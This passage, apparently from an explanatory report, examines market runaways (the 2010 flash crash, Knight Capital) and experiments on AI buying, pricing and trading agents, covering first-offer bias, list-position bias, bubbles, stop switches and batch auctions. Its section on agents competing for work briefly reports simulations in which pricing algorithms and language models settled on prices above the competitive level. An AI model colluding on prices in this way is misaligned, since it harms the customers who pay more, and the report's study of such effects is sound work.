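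Other explanations concern the links between markets. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a third paper titled *The Flash Crash*, found suggestive evidence that arbitrage between trading venues broke down, which left the seller with only the buyers on one venue. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices first stopped matching across venues were also the first to crash. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in the New York fund were arriving later and later. The recovery began just after the delay reached 90 seconds and the reports began to be labeled as late. They call this finding preliminary, but it means the five-second pause may deserve less credit for the recovery than it usually gets.

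Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", which still seems the best summary. The trigger is less useful to a forecaster than the state of the market, because a large order, a false order or a late data feed can turn up on any day. A forecaster can measure beforehand how many lasting buyers remain and how other programs respond when there are fewer of them.

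### Knight Capital: one firm's faulty software

A single firm can also do great damage without others reacting to it. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm explains how the loss happened.

Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The new software used a setting that had once turned on an old function, which Knight had stopped using but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting turned that function back on. The function was supposed to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but years earlier Knight had moved the code that tracked how much of the order was filled, so the function didn't stop. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

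The system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody treated them as warnings. When the losses began, engineers suspected the new code and removed it from the seven healthy servers, which switched on the old function on those servers too.

### What a runaway needs

The three cases suggest four conditions, although none of the cases meets all of them fully:

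| Condition | E-mini | Fly book | Knight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs react to one another's output | Yes | Yes | No, the program ignored even its own trades |
| They follow similar rules | The fast traders did, the fund company's program didn't | No, one undercut and the other added a margin | One firm only |
| Nothing outside the market holds them back | The selling program ignored price | Neither program checked what the book was worth | No limit on the total bought or sold |
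| The process outruns human checks | Yes, within minutes | Yes, at one step a day, because nobody looked | Yes, because staff misunderstood the fault |

Similar rules make many programs push in the same direction at once, but they are the least necessary of the four. Speed is relative, as it was in the race between hotel-booking agents. The book loop took more than seven weeks to get from $100 to its peak, and still nobody stopped it. If the two sellers had updated their prices every five minutes, 52 rounds would have taken less than four and a half hours and could have finished overnight.

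### Do AI agents meet the conditions?

Agents that set prices will often react to one another, since a rival's price is the easiest information to get. Shopping agents usually can't see what other agents are doing, but they may see the effects, such as a notice that only three rooms are left or a price that has just gone up. An agent that buys sooner because of these signs will create more of them for the next agent.

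The third condition looks more favourable. A language model can estimate roughly what a textbook costs and would probably flag a price of $1 million, which neither of the Amazon bots could do. But an accurate estimate isn't always enough to prevent a runaway reaction.

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, built an experimental market where a share's correct value was easy to calculate. Each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 units per period with equal probability, an average of 0.7, and cash earned 5% interest. A share was therefore worth 0.7/0.05, or 14 units, throughout the 20 periods. The traders were AI agents running on 14 models. Some markets had 20 copies of one model, and others had 12 agents on each of two models.

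Bubbles formed anyway. The agents expected recent price rises to continue, and they acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. During bubbles, they wrote that they were buying because the price was rising and planned to sell before it fell. That plan can make sense for one agent if the others are doing the same, so an outside value doesn't hold prices down unless enough traders act on it.

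Ouyang and Sui made the bubbles smaller with instructions that discouraged these habits, and larger with instructions that encouraged them. They suggest regulators could require the instructions that shrink bubbles. This would be hard to enforce, because a regulator can't easily read private prompts and a trader who expects a bubble may profit from riding it. A company that runs all the agents on its own platform could enforce such a rule more easily.

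The greatest danger from AI agents seems to be that they will behave alike, because millions of customers may rely on a few models. A simpler program caused this kind of failure in December 2014, when a fault in RepricerExpress cut the price of thousands of items on Amazon's British site to a penny for about an hour. Many small firms, otherwise unconnected, used the software to set their prices there.

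Some arithmetic shows how much variety can help. Suppose 1,000 agents hold refundable hotel bookings for a festival, and an ambiguous weather warning gives each a 5% chance of cancelling. The hotels can refill up to 400 rooms. Copies of the same model all decide alike, while different models decide independently:

| Models in use | Average cancellations | Chance of more than 400 | Chance that all 1,000 cancel |
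|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 5% | 5% |
| Two, with 500 agents each | 50 | About 10% | 0.25% |
| Ten, with 100 agents each | 50 | About 1 in 16,000 | Practically zero |

Moving from one model to two makes the worst case much rarer but an overload more common. Variety clearly helps only when no single model has a large share of the market. The table also overstates the benefit of variety, because real models don't decide independently. Ouyang and Sui think their agents picked up human trading habits from training data, and different companies train on much of the same text. Ten brands could therefore behave like two or three models. A platform can test this by giving all of them the same ambiguous news and counting how often they make the same choice.

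The cancellations resemble a bank run, and Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a model of runs to argue that AI will make crises faster and more severe. In their model, each trader chooses to leave or stay, and a crisis occurs if the share who leave reaches the system's resilience, θ. Staying always costs c, and returns b only if there is no crisis. A borderline trader considers every possible share of leavers equally likely, so they put the chance of avoiding a crisis at θ and expect staying to be worth bθ − c on average. That is zero when θ = c/b, and any less resilient system has a crisis.

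People often fail to get out in time, so suppose their attempts succeed with probability p, while those of AI agents always succeed. If a fraction μ of the traders are AI agents, the threshold becomes:

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

With c/b at 0.4 and p at one half, the threshold is 0.2 when all the traders are people, 0.3 when half are AI agents and 0.4 when all are. A market with a resilience of 0.25 would survive in the first case and collapse in the other two, even though the traders' information and preferences are the same in all three. The threshold rises because agents leave successfully more often, which gives everyone else more reason to leave first.

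Danielsson and Uthemann add that better information makes behaviour more all-or-nothing. Agents that can judge the system accurately won't flee a sound one, which is a benefit, but nearly all of them will flee a weak one. Shared data can also make runs self-fulfilling, because each agent can guess what the others have seen. This is all theory, and it assumes a speed advantage that agents would lose if they had to wait for a user's fingerprint before cancelling.

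A similar run could happen to a supplier. If a rumour spread that it was short of cash, hundreds of customers' purchasing agents might cancel their orders within minutes and make the rumour true. Requiring a day's notice for cancellations would give the supplier time to answer the rumour. Companies could also help by setting their agents to respond after different delays, so that the first few cancellations didn't look like a run.

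### Pauses and price bands

A trading pause stops all sales for a fixed time so that people can check what is happening and new buyers can arrive. The five-second pause in 2010 is the best evidence for such pauses, despite the doubt about the late trade reports. The following month, American exchanges began pausing trading in any large company's shares for five minutes if the price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes.

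China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 its stock exchanges introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. Investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before the index reached the limit. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators then suspended the rule.

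For pricing agents, a marketplace could freeze an item's price after it has doubled in a day and ask the seller to confirm it. For purchasing agents, it could pause sales of a product when orders jump to many times their usual level. Either measure would be more likely to work if the pause were short and certain to end, since agents would then gain less by rushing to act before it starts. But a pause on one site may just send the agents to another.

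A price band rejects orders outside a set range but lets trading continue within it. Whether it works depends on the reference price. A ceiling of three times the book's normal price of $100 would have stopped the Amazon loop in its fifth round, but a rule against raising a price by more than 30% a day would never have stopped it, because each daily step was 26.8%.

Bands can also keep prices wrong. American exchanges replaced their simple pauses with bands that trigger a five-minute halt if a price stays at the edge. On 24 August 2015, according to the SEC, this system halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds were trading far below the value of the shares they held, and the halts made it harder for arbitrageurs to correct their prices. A band in an online market could also block a real price rise during a shortage, and the goods would then go to the fastest agent.

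A platform can also cancel sales at absurd prices afterwards. The exchanges did this in 2010 for trades more than 60% away from pre-crash prices, but traders hadn't known the threshold in advance. Someone who buys in a crash and sells something else to cover the risk can lose heavily if the exchange cancels only the purchase, so an unclear rule drives away the buyers a falling market needs. Publishing the threshold beforehand avoids most of that problem.

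### Limits and stop switches

A pre-trade limit checks each order before it goes out and blocks any that would exceed a set amount. A cap on Knight's total position that automatically blocked further orders would have contained the loss without anyone having to understand the fault. The SEC already required such controls, and it fined Knight $12 million for violating that rule.

The spending cap that some Muse users at Walmart can choose is a small version of this. It protects the user but not the market, because 100,000 agents with a $500 cap each can still spend $50 million on the same product in a minute. A limit on runaways therefore also has to apply to total spending, which only the platform or the company that runs the agents can see. Such a limit may refuse legitimate purchases late in a busy day. It must also count orders that are still waiting for confirmation, or an agent that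 gets no reply may order the same thing repeatedly, much as Knight's program did.

A stop switch shuts a program down completely. Knight's staff had no tested procedure for doing this quickly, and their attempted repair made things worse. For AI agents, the user, the agent's operator and the platform would each need a switch. The operator's switch matters most when a fault affects every copy of a model. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can leave someone with a flight but no hotel, so the switch should block new commitments first and leave existing bookings for a person to sort out.

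Automatic stop switches are riskier when everyone sets them alike. In the May 2010 flash crash, each firm that stopped trading after a sharp price move was protecting itself sensibly, but so many stopped at once that shares in sound companies briefly had no real buyers. If sellers' agents all withdraw their goods when prices look abnormal, customers will find nothing to buy and the remaining agents will see even more abnormal prices. Operators can reduce this risk by using different thresholds and by having an agent cut the size of its orders in steps before it stops.

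## Testing whether language-model agents behave like earlier bots

GPT-4o bid late in an eBay-style auction, which is one sign that older markets can help forecast what AI agents will do. But a speed race can develop only if someone's agent favours whoever comes first and the people it deals with notice this and spend money on coming first. Researchers have tested the first condition several times, with conflicting results, but have barely tested the second.

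### A simulated market of restaurants and contractors

The closest thing to a speed race appears in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation built mostly at Microsoft. Some of its agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a directory and messages some restaurants, whose agents answer questions and can make a formal offer listing dishes and a price. The customer's agent then pays for an offer. A second version replaces the restaurants with contractors. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

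A purchase succeeds only if it includes everything the customer asked for. The customer then gains the value of the order, which Bansal and colleagues set at twice its average price, minus the price paid. An order that costs $20 on average is worth $40, so a customer who gets it for $18 gains $22. A customer who asked for live music and pays $18 for a meal without it loses $18. Each customer's agent had instructions to find a suitable business at the lowest price.

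The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and some smaller open models. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain. With an ordinary search, returning 100 results instead of three reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

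Bansal and colleagues then compared how often agents accepted the first, second and third offers to arrive. Agents accepted the first 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, but in the weakest case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, the advantage was 4.5-fold. It chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

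These rates don't measure how much customers lost. A companion test of list order used three identical businesses. If the offers here were also identical, an agent lost nothing by taking the first one, although it couldn't have known that without looking at the others. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 did better than a random choice among suitable businesses would have, so it must have compared some prices. Still, Bansal and colleagues suspect that taking the first offer helps explain the harm from longer lists, because an agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first.

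### How impatient buyers could make sellers race

Suppose a homeowner wants a fence built next month, and their agent asks three firms for quotes. Each firm would make $400 on the job. If the agent chooses among them at GPT-4.1's rates, the first firm to reply can expect $240 and the last about $53. Replying first instead of last is therefore worth $187 per enquiry, or $18,700 a month for a firm with 100 enquiries, even though the homeowner doesn't care whether a quote takes two seconds or two minutes.

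If one firm buys faster software for $5,000 a month, the other two have good reason to buy it too. Once all three have it, the order of their replies depends on luck, so each firm wins a third of the jobs, as before, but together they spend $15,000 a month on speed. A slow firm could offer a discount instead, but that won't help if the agent has already paid another firm. The fast firms might even raise their prices.

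This is the reverse of the ticket sale, where buyers race to reach a seller. Here, sellers gain from arriving first because the buyer's agent doesn't wait. Unlike picking off, this doesn't require an out-of-date price.

The speed race would probably stop well before response times reached microseconds. In this marketplace, an agent has to fetch its messages, and a language model may take several seconds between steps, so replies that arrive during the same step reach the agent together. A firm would need to be fast enough to make the first batch, much as a bidder on an advertising exchange has to meet the time limit, but would gain little from being faster.

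Bansal and colleagues did not observe such a race. Neither the agents nor the businesses in their markets learned from earlier rounds, so no business could discover that speed was profitable and then invest in it.

### Whether newer models still favour what comes first

A more recent study, *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), tested 28 models, including GPT-5.4 from March 2026, on 3,600 hotel bookings. Each booking was a choice between two or three options based on 179 real New York hotels, and every choice appeared twice, with the order changed the second time. When there are two hotels, an agent that always picks the cheaper one will choose the first-listed hotel in exactly half of these showings, whereas an agent that goes only by list position and takes the top option will choose it every time.

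Kireyev makes this a condition for measuring anything else. If a model picks the earlier-listed hotel more than 85% of the time, or less than 15%, its bookings reveal too little about what it values. For the models that pass, the log-odds of booking hotel A instead of hotel B are:

c + f(price of A) − f(price of B) + weighted differences in quality

Here c is the effect of being listed first, and f describes how the model responds to price. Changing the order of the hotels separates c from the other terms because their prices and ratings stay the same.

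Five models failed, all of them small and open. Llama 3.2 1B took the first-listed hotel every time, and the other four did so in 88% to 99.5% of cases. The remaining 23 passed, although some still favored one position. Mistral-Nemo 12B chose the earlier hotel 81% of the time, while Qwen3 models tended to choose the later one.

Kireyev's hotels appeared together, so the experiment tests the order of a list, not the order of arrival. It therefore doesn't show that newer models have lost the bias towards early offers. In Bansal and colleagues' companion test of list order, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had already chosen each of the three identical businesses about equally often, but the same models rushed to accept the first offer when offers arrived one at a time.

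List order was also a modest problem for most capable models in other experiments. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), AI shoppers chose the first of two options in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when little else separated the two. For models that responded to price, coming first was worth a price difference of at most 3.2%. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that most models showed little position bias in randomly ordered lists, and less than people did.

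An experiment in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the order of arrival. Its agents viewed two product pages one after the other, in separate browser tabs. When the products had the same rating, 13 of 17 models showed a significant order effect, but most of these favoured the second product. With price and rating both equal, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 47 percentage points less likely to choose the product it saw first. For OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the difference was about five points or less and could have been due to chance. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the first product.

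The two results seem compatible. Cherep and colleagues' agents knew there were two products and could look at both. The agents in the marketplace had to decide whether to wait for an offer that might never come. Their bias therefore looks more like a habit of stopping early than a preference for whatever comes first. If so, it should be fairly easy to fix. An agent's maker could tell it to collect three offers before paying, or a platform could impose a waiting period before offers are compared. Nobody in these studies tried either remedy or repeated the arrival test on a model from 2026.

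### Shelf position and sudden changes in taste

List order matters more when an agent shops from a crowded page. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels to separate the effect of each. The shoppers were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to choose something that would suit a typical person.

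All three models selected products more often when they were in the top row, but the columns they favoured differed. GPT-4.1 favoured the first, Claude the middle two and Gemini the right-hand side. For Claude, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its chance of selection from 4.5% to about 22%. A seller that moved up a row could roughly double its price and still sell as often to Claude or GPT-4.1. With Gemini, it could raise its price by 17%.

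Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The position bias also persisted when they received a plain data list instead of a web page. Telling them to put price first made all three models far more sensitive to price and weakened the effect of position, but did not eliminate it.

Sellers can compete for this advantage without being fast, by buying a better position or rewriting their listings. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite one product's description in each category, using only true features. In a quarter of cases, this significantly raised the product's share of sales, and one mousepad gained 22 percentage points. On a page like this one, wording and position may determine which seller gains the advantage.

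The agents' choices can also change suddenly when a provider updates the model. While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official one. When they reran the experiment with the same products and prices, a Fitbit watch and a Kenmore washing machine each lost about 25 percentage points of market share. The best-selling lamp and toilet paper changed too, and a slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top. Unlike a bot's owner, who changes its behaviour by editing its rules, an agent's user may never learn that anything has changed.

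If a fifth of a shop's customers relied on this agent, a 25-point fall among them would take five points off the seller's total sales. A shared bias also does more damage than scattered mistakes. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that agents' errors leave market prices roughly right only if the errors are independent and cancel out, and no single buyer has much effect on prices. Thousands of copies of one model that all favour the top row don't meet either condition very well.

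The more concentrated the market for agents becomes, the more customers one update can affect. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, simulated ten users who chose among AI services and returned to those that answered correctly. The most accurate service, Qwen3, won 58% of queries in the second half of the simulation when it had been available from the start, but only 36% when it entered halfway through. An early lead could plausibly leave many shoppers with the same agent, though a simulation of ten users is weak evidence for a forecast.

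### When agents trade with one another

In a stock exchange's order book, both buyers and sellers can name prices. The economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that people trading in a similar way quickly find the price that balances supply and demand, even though each knows only the most they would pay or the least they would accept. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment with AI agents. Because nobody could profit by reselling, the study complements the asset-market experiments in which agents produced bubbles.

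The market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, and each group's limits ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Each agent could trade one unit per round. At the balancing price of $2, six trades would take place, and buyers and sellers would together gain $7.50. The program chose an agent at random for each of up to 300 turns, and that agent could improve on the best standing offer or accept one from the other side.

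The table gives the range across five rounds, averaged over ten runs for the AI agents. The last column shows how widely final-round prices were scattered around $2, as a percentage of $2.

| Traders | Trades per round | Share of the possible gain | Scatter of prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2 to 3.8 | 36% to 67% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3 to 5.4 | 58% to 83% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 to 6.2 | 79% to 91% | 11.7% |
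| Smith's human traders | 5 to 7 | not given | 3.5% |

In its worst round, GPT-5.4 captured about $2.70 of the available $7.50. Its agents kept improving their offers by one cent and rarely accepted an offer until the gap between buyers and sellers had almost closed. By then, the round was often over. More turns might have helped, but if each turn takes a few seconds and some computing, this approach uses a lot of both to sell six items.

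The smallest model did best, which Struski and colleagues did not expect and cannot explain. This result is a reason not to assume that more capable agents will make markets work better.

When one side made the first offer, GPT-5.4 agents on the other side nearly always began at their own limit, a price that would leave them no profit if accepted. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes a milder effect in one-to-one bargaining, where higher opening prices from the seller generally led to higher final prices, and buyers paid less on average when they opened. An agent may therefore gain by going first, as a fast trader does, but its advantage comes from influencing what the other side considers a reasonable price.

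### When agents compete for work

Only one of these experiments put AI agents and fixed-rule bots in the same market. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a freelance platform with eight language models and two bots. In each of 100 rounds, the platform listed 16 jobs, each with a budget. A competitor could either bid for jobs, winning at most three, or skip the round and train to improve its skills.

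The platform scored each bid by reputation and price, with somewhat more weight on reputation. Halving a price raised the score by about a third. The platform added some randomness to represent clients' tastes. One bot, the specialist, worked through tasks in a fixed order and bid 90% of the budget. The other, the greedy bot, pursued the best-paid jobs and bid 80% of it.

| Competitor | Market share | Average winning bid, as a share of the budget | Win rate |
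|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 55% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 74% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 73% | 53% |
| Specialist bot | 7.1% | 91% | 34% |
| Greedy bot | 5.2% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 86% | 19% |

Seven of the eight models beat both bots, using different strategies. GPT-OSS-120B undercut heavily, while Gemini spent 13% of its rounds training. The bots were simple, and a professional's bot would be harder to beat. Even so, a forecast that assumed every competitor follows a fixed rule would not have predicted this variety.

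The platform collected all bids before assigning jobs, so agents gained nothing by bidding first and competed on price and reputation instead. When Chiu and colleagues revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another, prices kept falling and agents trained less. Agents trained more when they were paid for the quality of their work. These results support the idea that agents, like bots, put their effort into whatever a market rewards.

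An AI agent can also take on many jobs at once, which may let a few agents dominate. Chiu and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets an equal share and close to 1 when one competitor gets nearly everything. The coefficient fell from 0.70 with a single type of job to 0.24 with 64 types, because agents could build a reputation in different niches. The agents in that test chose their actions at random, so the result shows the effect of the market's structure but doesn't tell us what language models would choose.

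Pricing algorithms may also learn to avoid competing. Hadfield and Koh survey simulations in which independent learning algorithms, and later language models, settled on prices above the competitive level. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations that adopted pricing software around 2017. But high prices alone don't prove collusion. Struski and colleagues' agents often traded above $2 because they failed to find the balancing price.

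### The case for expecting faster and faster bargaining

Tomašev and colleagues predict high-frequency negotiation mainly by analogy with the speed race among trading algorithms. Assistants can exchange offers far more often than their users could, so small differences in ability may add up. An assistant that gets 1% more off each of 200 purchases of $50 a year saves its user an extra $100.

The bias towards early offers and the one-cent haggling both fit this prediction. But when two agents bargain only with each other, the pace depends on the slower one, and a quick reply gives neither an advantage by itself. Speed matters if a third party can take the deal first. The GPT-5.4 experiment also suggests that more haggling can mean fewer deals, which would give users a reason to want less haggling.

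### The case that agents will search instead of race

Shares in a company are identical, so when two firms offer the same price, only timing distinguishes their offers. Restaurants and contractors differ in quality, so an agent comparing them can ignore which replied first. Agents also take seconds to act. As with restaurant bookings, their makers pay part of the cost of queries, which gives them some reason to limit the number.

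*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) makes the more optimistic argument that agents lower the costs of searching, communicating and drawing up contracts. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of making a deal shape how firms and markets are organised. Agents could also make new kinds of market practical by making it easier to find out what people want and verify who they are. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* gives the example of an agent that replaces an apartment broker, and predicts the largest effects where stakes are high, options are many and sellers know more than buyers.

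Suppose a buyer collects quotes for a repair, and firms' prices are spread evenly between $100 and $200. The lowest of n quotes then averages 100 + 100/(n + 1) dollars, and one more quote lowers that average by 100/((n + 1)(n + 2)) dollars.

| Who searches | Cost per quote | Quotes worth collecting | Average price | Price plus search costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person on the phone | $6 | 3 | $125 | $143 |
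| An agent that compares | $0.05 | 44 | $102 | $104 |
| An agent that takes the first offer | $0.05 | 1 | $150 | $150 |

An agent that compares offers saves its user $39, while one that takes the first offer leaves its user worse off than shopping by telephone. The optimistic and pessimistic forecasts can therefore assume the same low cost per query and differ only in whether the agent waits to compare offers.

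The example leaves out the firms, which now have to prepare 44 quotes per job instead of three. Shahidi and colleagues accept that agents may cause congestion and that sellers may make prices harder to compare, and they consider the net effect an open question. Agents can also make worse matches than people do. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which agents search an unlimited number of possible partners but slightly misunderstand their users. When enough traits matter, people in the model do better by meeting just two candidates themselves.

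The case for search seems stronger when goods differ, provided agents learn to wait. When identical goods are in short supply, such as tickets at a fixed price, agents have nothing to compare, so how earlier bots behaved remains the better guide.

### Observations that would decide between them

A platform can measure an agent's impatience before letting it loose on real customers:

1. Send the agent three suitable offers at the same price, in random order and ten seconds apart. Use the instructions that real users would give. With 400 trials, the measured share for each offer will be accurate to within about five percentage points.
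2. Make the last offer cheaper, and increase the discount until the agent chooses it half the time. This is the price of being first. If a 2% discount is enough, sellers have little reason to invest in speed. If the agent ignores a discount of 30%, they have plenty.
3. Repeat the test with all three offers delivered together, to separate the order of arrival from the order of a list.
4. Let simulated sellers spend a budget on either faster replies or lower prices over many rounds, and see which they choose. This is the step missing from Bansal and colleagues' experiment.
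5. Run everything again after each model update.

It helps to measure gains from negotiation both before and after deducting the cost of delay, as *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) does for supply contracts, because an agent that wins an extra 1% by haggling for a week may have lost money for its owner.

Once agents are trading for real, the two forecasts predict different patterns:

| Measure | If sellers are racing | If agents are searching |
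|---|---|---|
| Time businesses take to reply | Keeps falling, long after customers would notice | Levels off |
| Offers an agent reads before paying | Usually one | Several |
| Prices for the same item | Stay far apart | Move closer together |
| Sales lost by a good but slow seller | Many | Few |

Falling reply times alone would be weak evidence, because software gets faster anyway. The evidence would be stronger if businesses also paid extra for speed while their prices and quality stayed the same. A platform could test the last row directly by delaying a random sample of replies by a few seconds and comparing sales with those from undelayed replies.

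## Collecting requests into batches: batch auctions and ballots

If such tests show that agents or sellers are racing, a platform can stop rewarding whoever comes first, for example by collecting requests for a set time and treating them as if they had all arrived together. This is a batch auction when buyers and sellers name their own prices, and a ballot when the price is fixed. Budish and colleagues proposed batch auctions as the remedy for the speed race in their model.

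### Clearing five orders by hand

Suppose an exchange collects orders for a tenth of a second without showing them to anyone, and receives five:

- Dana will buy 100 shares at up to $10.06.
- Eli will buy 60 shares at up to $10.04.
- Fay will buy 40 shares at up to $10.04.
- Ann will sell 100 shares at $10.00 or more.
- Ben will sell 50 shares at $10.02 or more.

The exchange then adds up how many shares people want to buy and sell at each price:

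| Price | Buyers want | Sellers offer | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| $10.02 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| $10.04 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| $10.06 | 100 | 150 | 100 |

Any price from $10.02 to $10.04 would let 150 shares trade, which is the maximum possible. At $10.02 or $10.03, some buyers willing to pay more would miss out, so the exchange sets the price at $10.04 and everyone trades at that price. Dana gets all her shares because her limit is above $10.04. Eli and Fay share the remaining 50 in proportion to the size of their orders, so Eli gets 30 and Fay gets 20. In an ordinary order book, Eli would have got all 50 if his order had arrived a microsecond before Fay's.

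### What a head start is still worth

In the earlier example of picking off, news made Ann's offer at $10.02 out of date. Her message to withdraw it took eight milliseconds, and her rival's order took five. If the exchange clears every 100 milliseconds, the outcome depends on when the news breaks:

- More than eight milliseconds before the end of a batch, Ann withdraws in time.
- Less than five milliseconds before the end, neither message arrives until the next batch, and Ann's withdrawal takes effect before that one clears.
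- In the three milliseconds between, the rival's order gets into the batch and Ann's withdrawal doesn't.

The rival's head start therefore matters only 3% of the time. If news comes at random moments, a lead of d matters in a fraction d/L of batches of length L. *Libra* (2019), a paper on fair ways to match orders, applies the same reasoning to two traders who want the same offer. A trader who is a millisecond slower wins 25% of the time with two-millisecond batches and 33% with three-millisecond ones. With 100-millisecond batches, the slower trader would win 49.5% of the time. The typical winning margin in London was at least five microseconds, and a five-microsecond lead would matter in one 100-millisecond batch in 20,000.

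Ann also has some protection in the remaining 3% of cases. If two rivals get into the batch, they compete for her 100 shares without seeing each other's bids. A bid of $10.05 will lose to one of $10.08, so both bid close to the new value of $10.10, and Ann sells at about that price. A firm that wants to win more often has to pay more, and the money goes to Ann instead of to a cable company.

This works only if at least two rivals arrive in time. A rival who is alone in the batch can still buy at $10.02. *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (2020) presents a model in which a rival is more likely to be alone when auctions are very frequent, because each batch contains fewer traders. Even so, fast traders in the model gain less from batches than from continuous trading.

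### How long a batch should last

A platform can choose its batch length based on the head start it wants to neutralise. To make a head start worth no more than 1% of the prize, the batch must last at least 100 times as long as the head start. Stock exchanges could do this with batches that last a fraction of a second, but if one AI agent responds two seconds faster than another, the batch would have to last at least 200 seconds.

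Longer batches also make people wait half the interval on average. Du and Zhu (2016), in *What is the Optimal Trading Frequency in Financial Markets?*, weighed this delay against a drawback of trading too often. Suppose a fund wants to buy 10,000 shares, and a large order would push up the price. The fund may buy most of them now if the next auction is an hour away, but if it is only a second away, the fund buys a few and waits. When everybody trades like this, shares move more slowly to the people who value them most, even though there are more auctions. They prove that between pieces of news, this loss outweighs the benefit of having more chances to trade.

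The best interval therefore depends on how news arrives. If it comes on a schedule and traders start out in the same position, there should be one auction per piece of news, right after it comes out. If news is unpredictable, the market should clear more often, at a rate of at least:

(nα/2 − 1/3) × μ

Here n is the number of traders and μ is how often news arrives. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when traders have more reason to fear that others know something they don't. If news comes every ten minutes on average and α is 0.5, a market with 20 traders should clear at least once every two minutes or so, and one with 200 traders at least once every 12 seconds.

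Du and Zhu applied the model to 146 American stocks and four futures contracts. For the futures and the more active half of the stocks, the best rate was between a few and a few thousand auctions a second. For small companies' shares, it was one auction every few seconds or minutes. They warn that only the orders of magnitude mean much.

They also measured only how well trading moves shares to the people who value them, not what firms spend on speed. Counting that spending would favour longer intervals. But even short intervals help. At 2,000 auctions a second, a five-microsecond lead would matter in only 1% of batches, though firms a millisecond behind would still lose out.

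A platform that wants to prevent crashes needs a much longer interval between batches. In the theory in *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015), batches of up to a second do little to steady prices, and the market would have to clear about once an hour. The same interval is therefore unlikely to stop both a speed race and a runaway reaction.

### Taiwan's shorter batches

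The best field evidence comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange ran on batch auctions for years. The exchange cut the time between auctions from 25 seconds to 20 in 2010, to 15 in 2013, and to 10 and then 5 in 2014. *Call Auction Frequency and Market Quality* (Twu and Wang, 2017) compares the six months before and after each cut for 80 to 89 large companies.

| Interval | Auctions that produced a trade | Best of the five for |
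|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 80% | Accurate prices |
| 20 seconds | 74% | |
| 15 seconds | 63% | |
| 10 seconds | 54% | Stability |
| 5 seconds | 37% | Ease of trading, and all three combined |

The overall win for five seconds depends on giving the three goals equal weight. Most changes in price accuracy were also too small to distinguish from chance, so the case for 25 seconds is weak.

The average trade shrank from about 70,000 shares with 20-second auctions to 26,000 with 5-second ones. This fits Du and Zhu's model, in which traders make smaller trades when they have more chances to trade. Twu and Wang applied Du and Zhu's formula to Taiwan's 5-second market and got a best interval of less than a tenth of a second, while a rival formula gave one to three seconds. Theory can therefore narrow the choice of interval, but a platform would still have to experiment.

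### Taiwan without batches

On 23 March 2020, Taiwan switched to continuous trading and kept auctions only for the start and end of the day, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024). If batches protect traders who post quotes, those traders should have lost more from being picked off after the switch.

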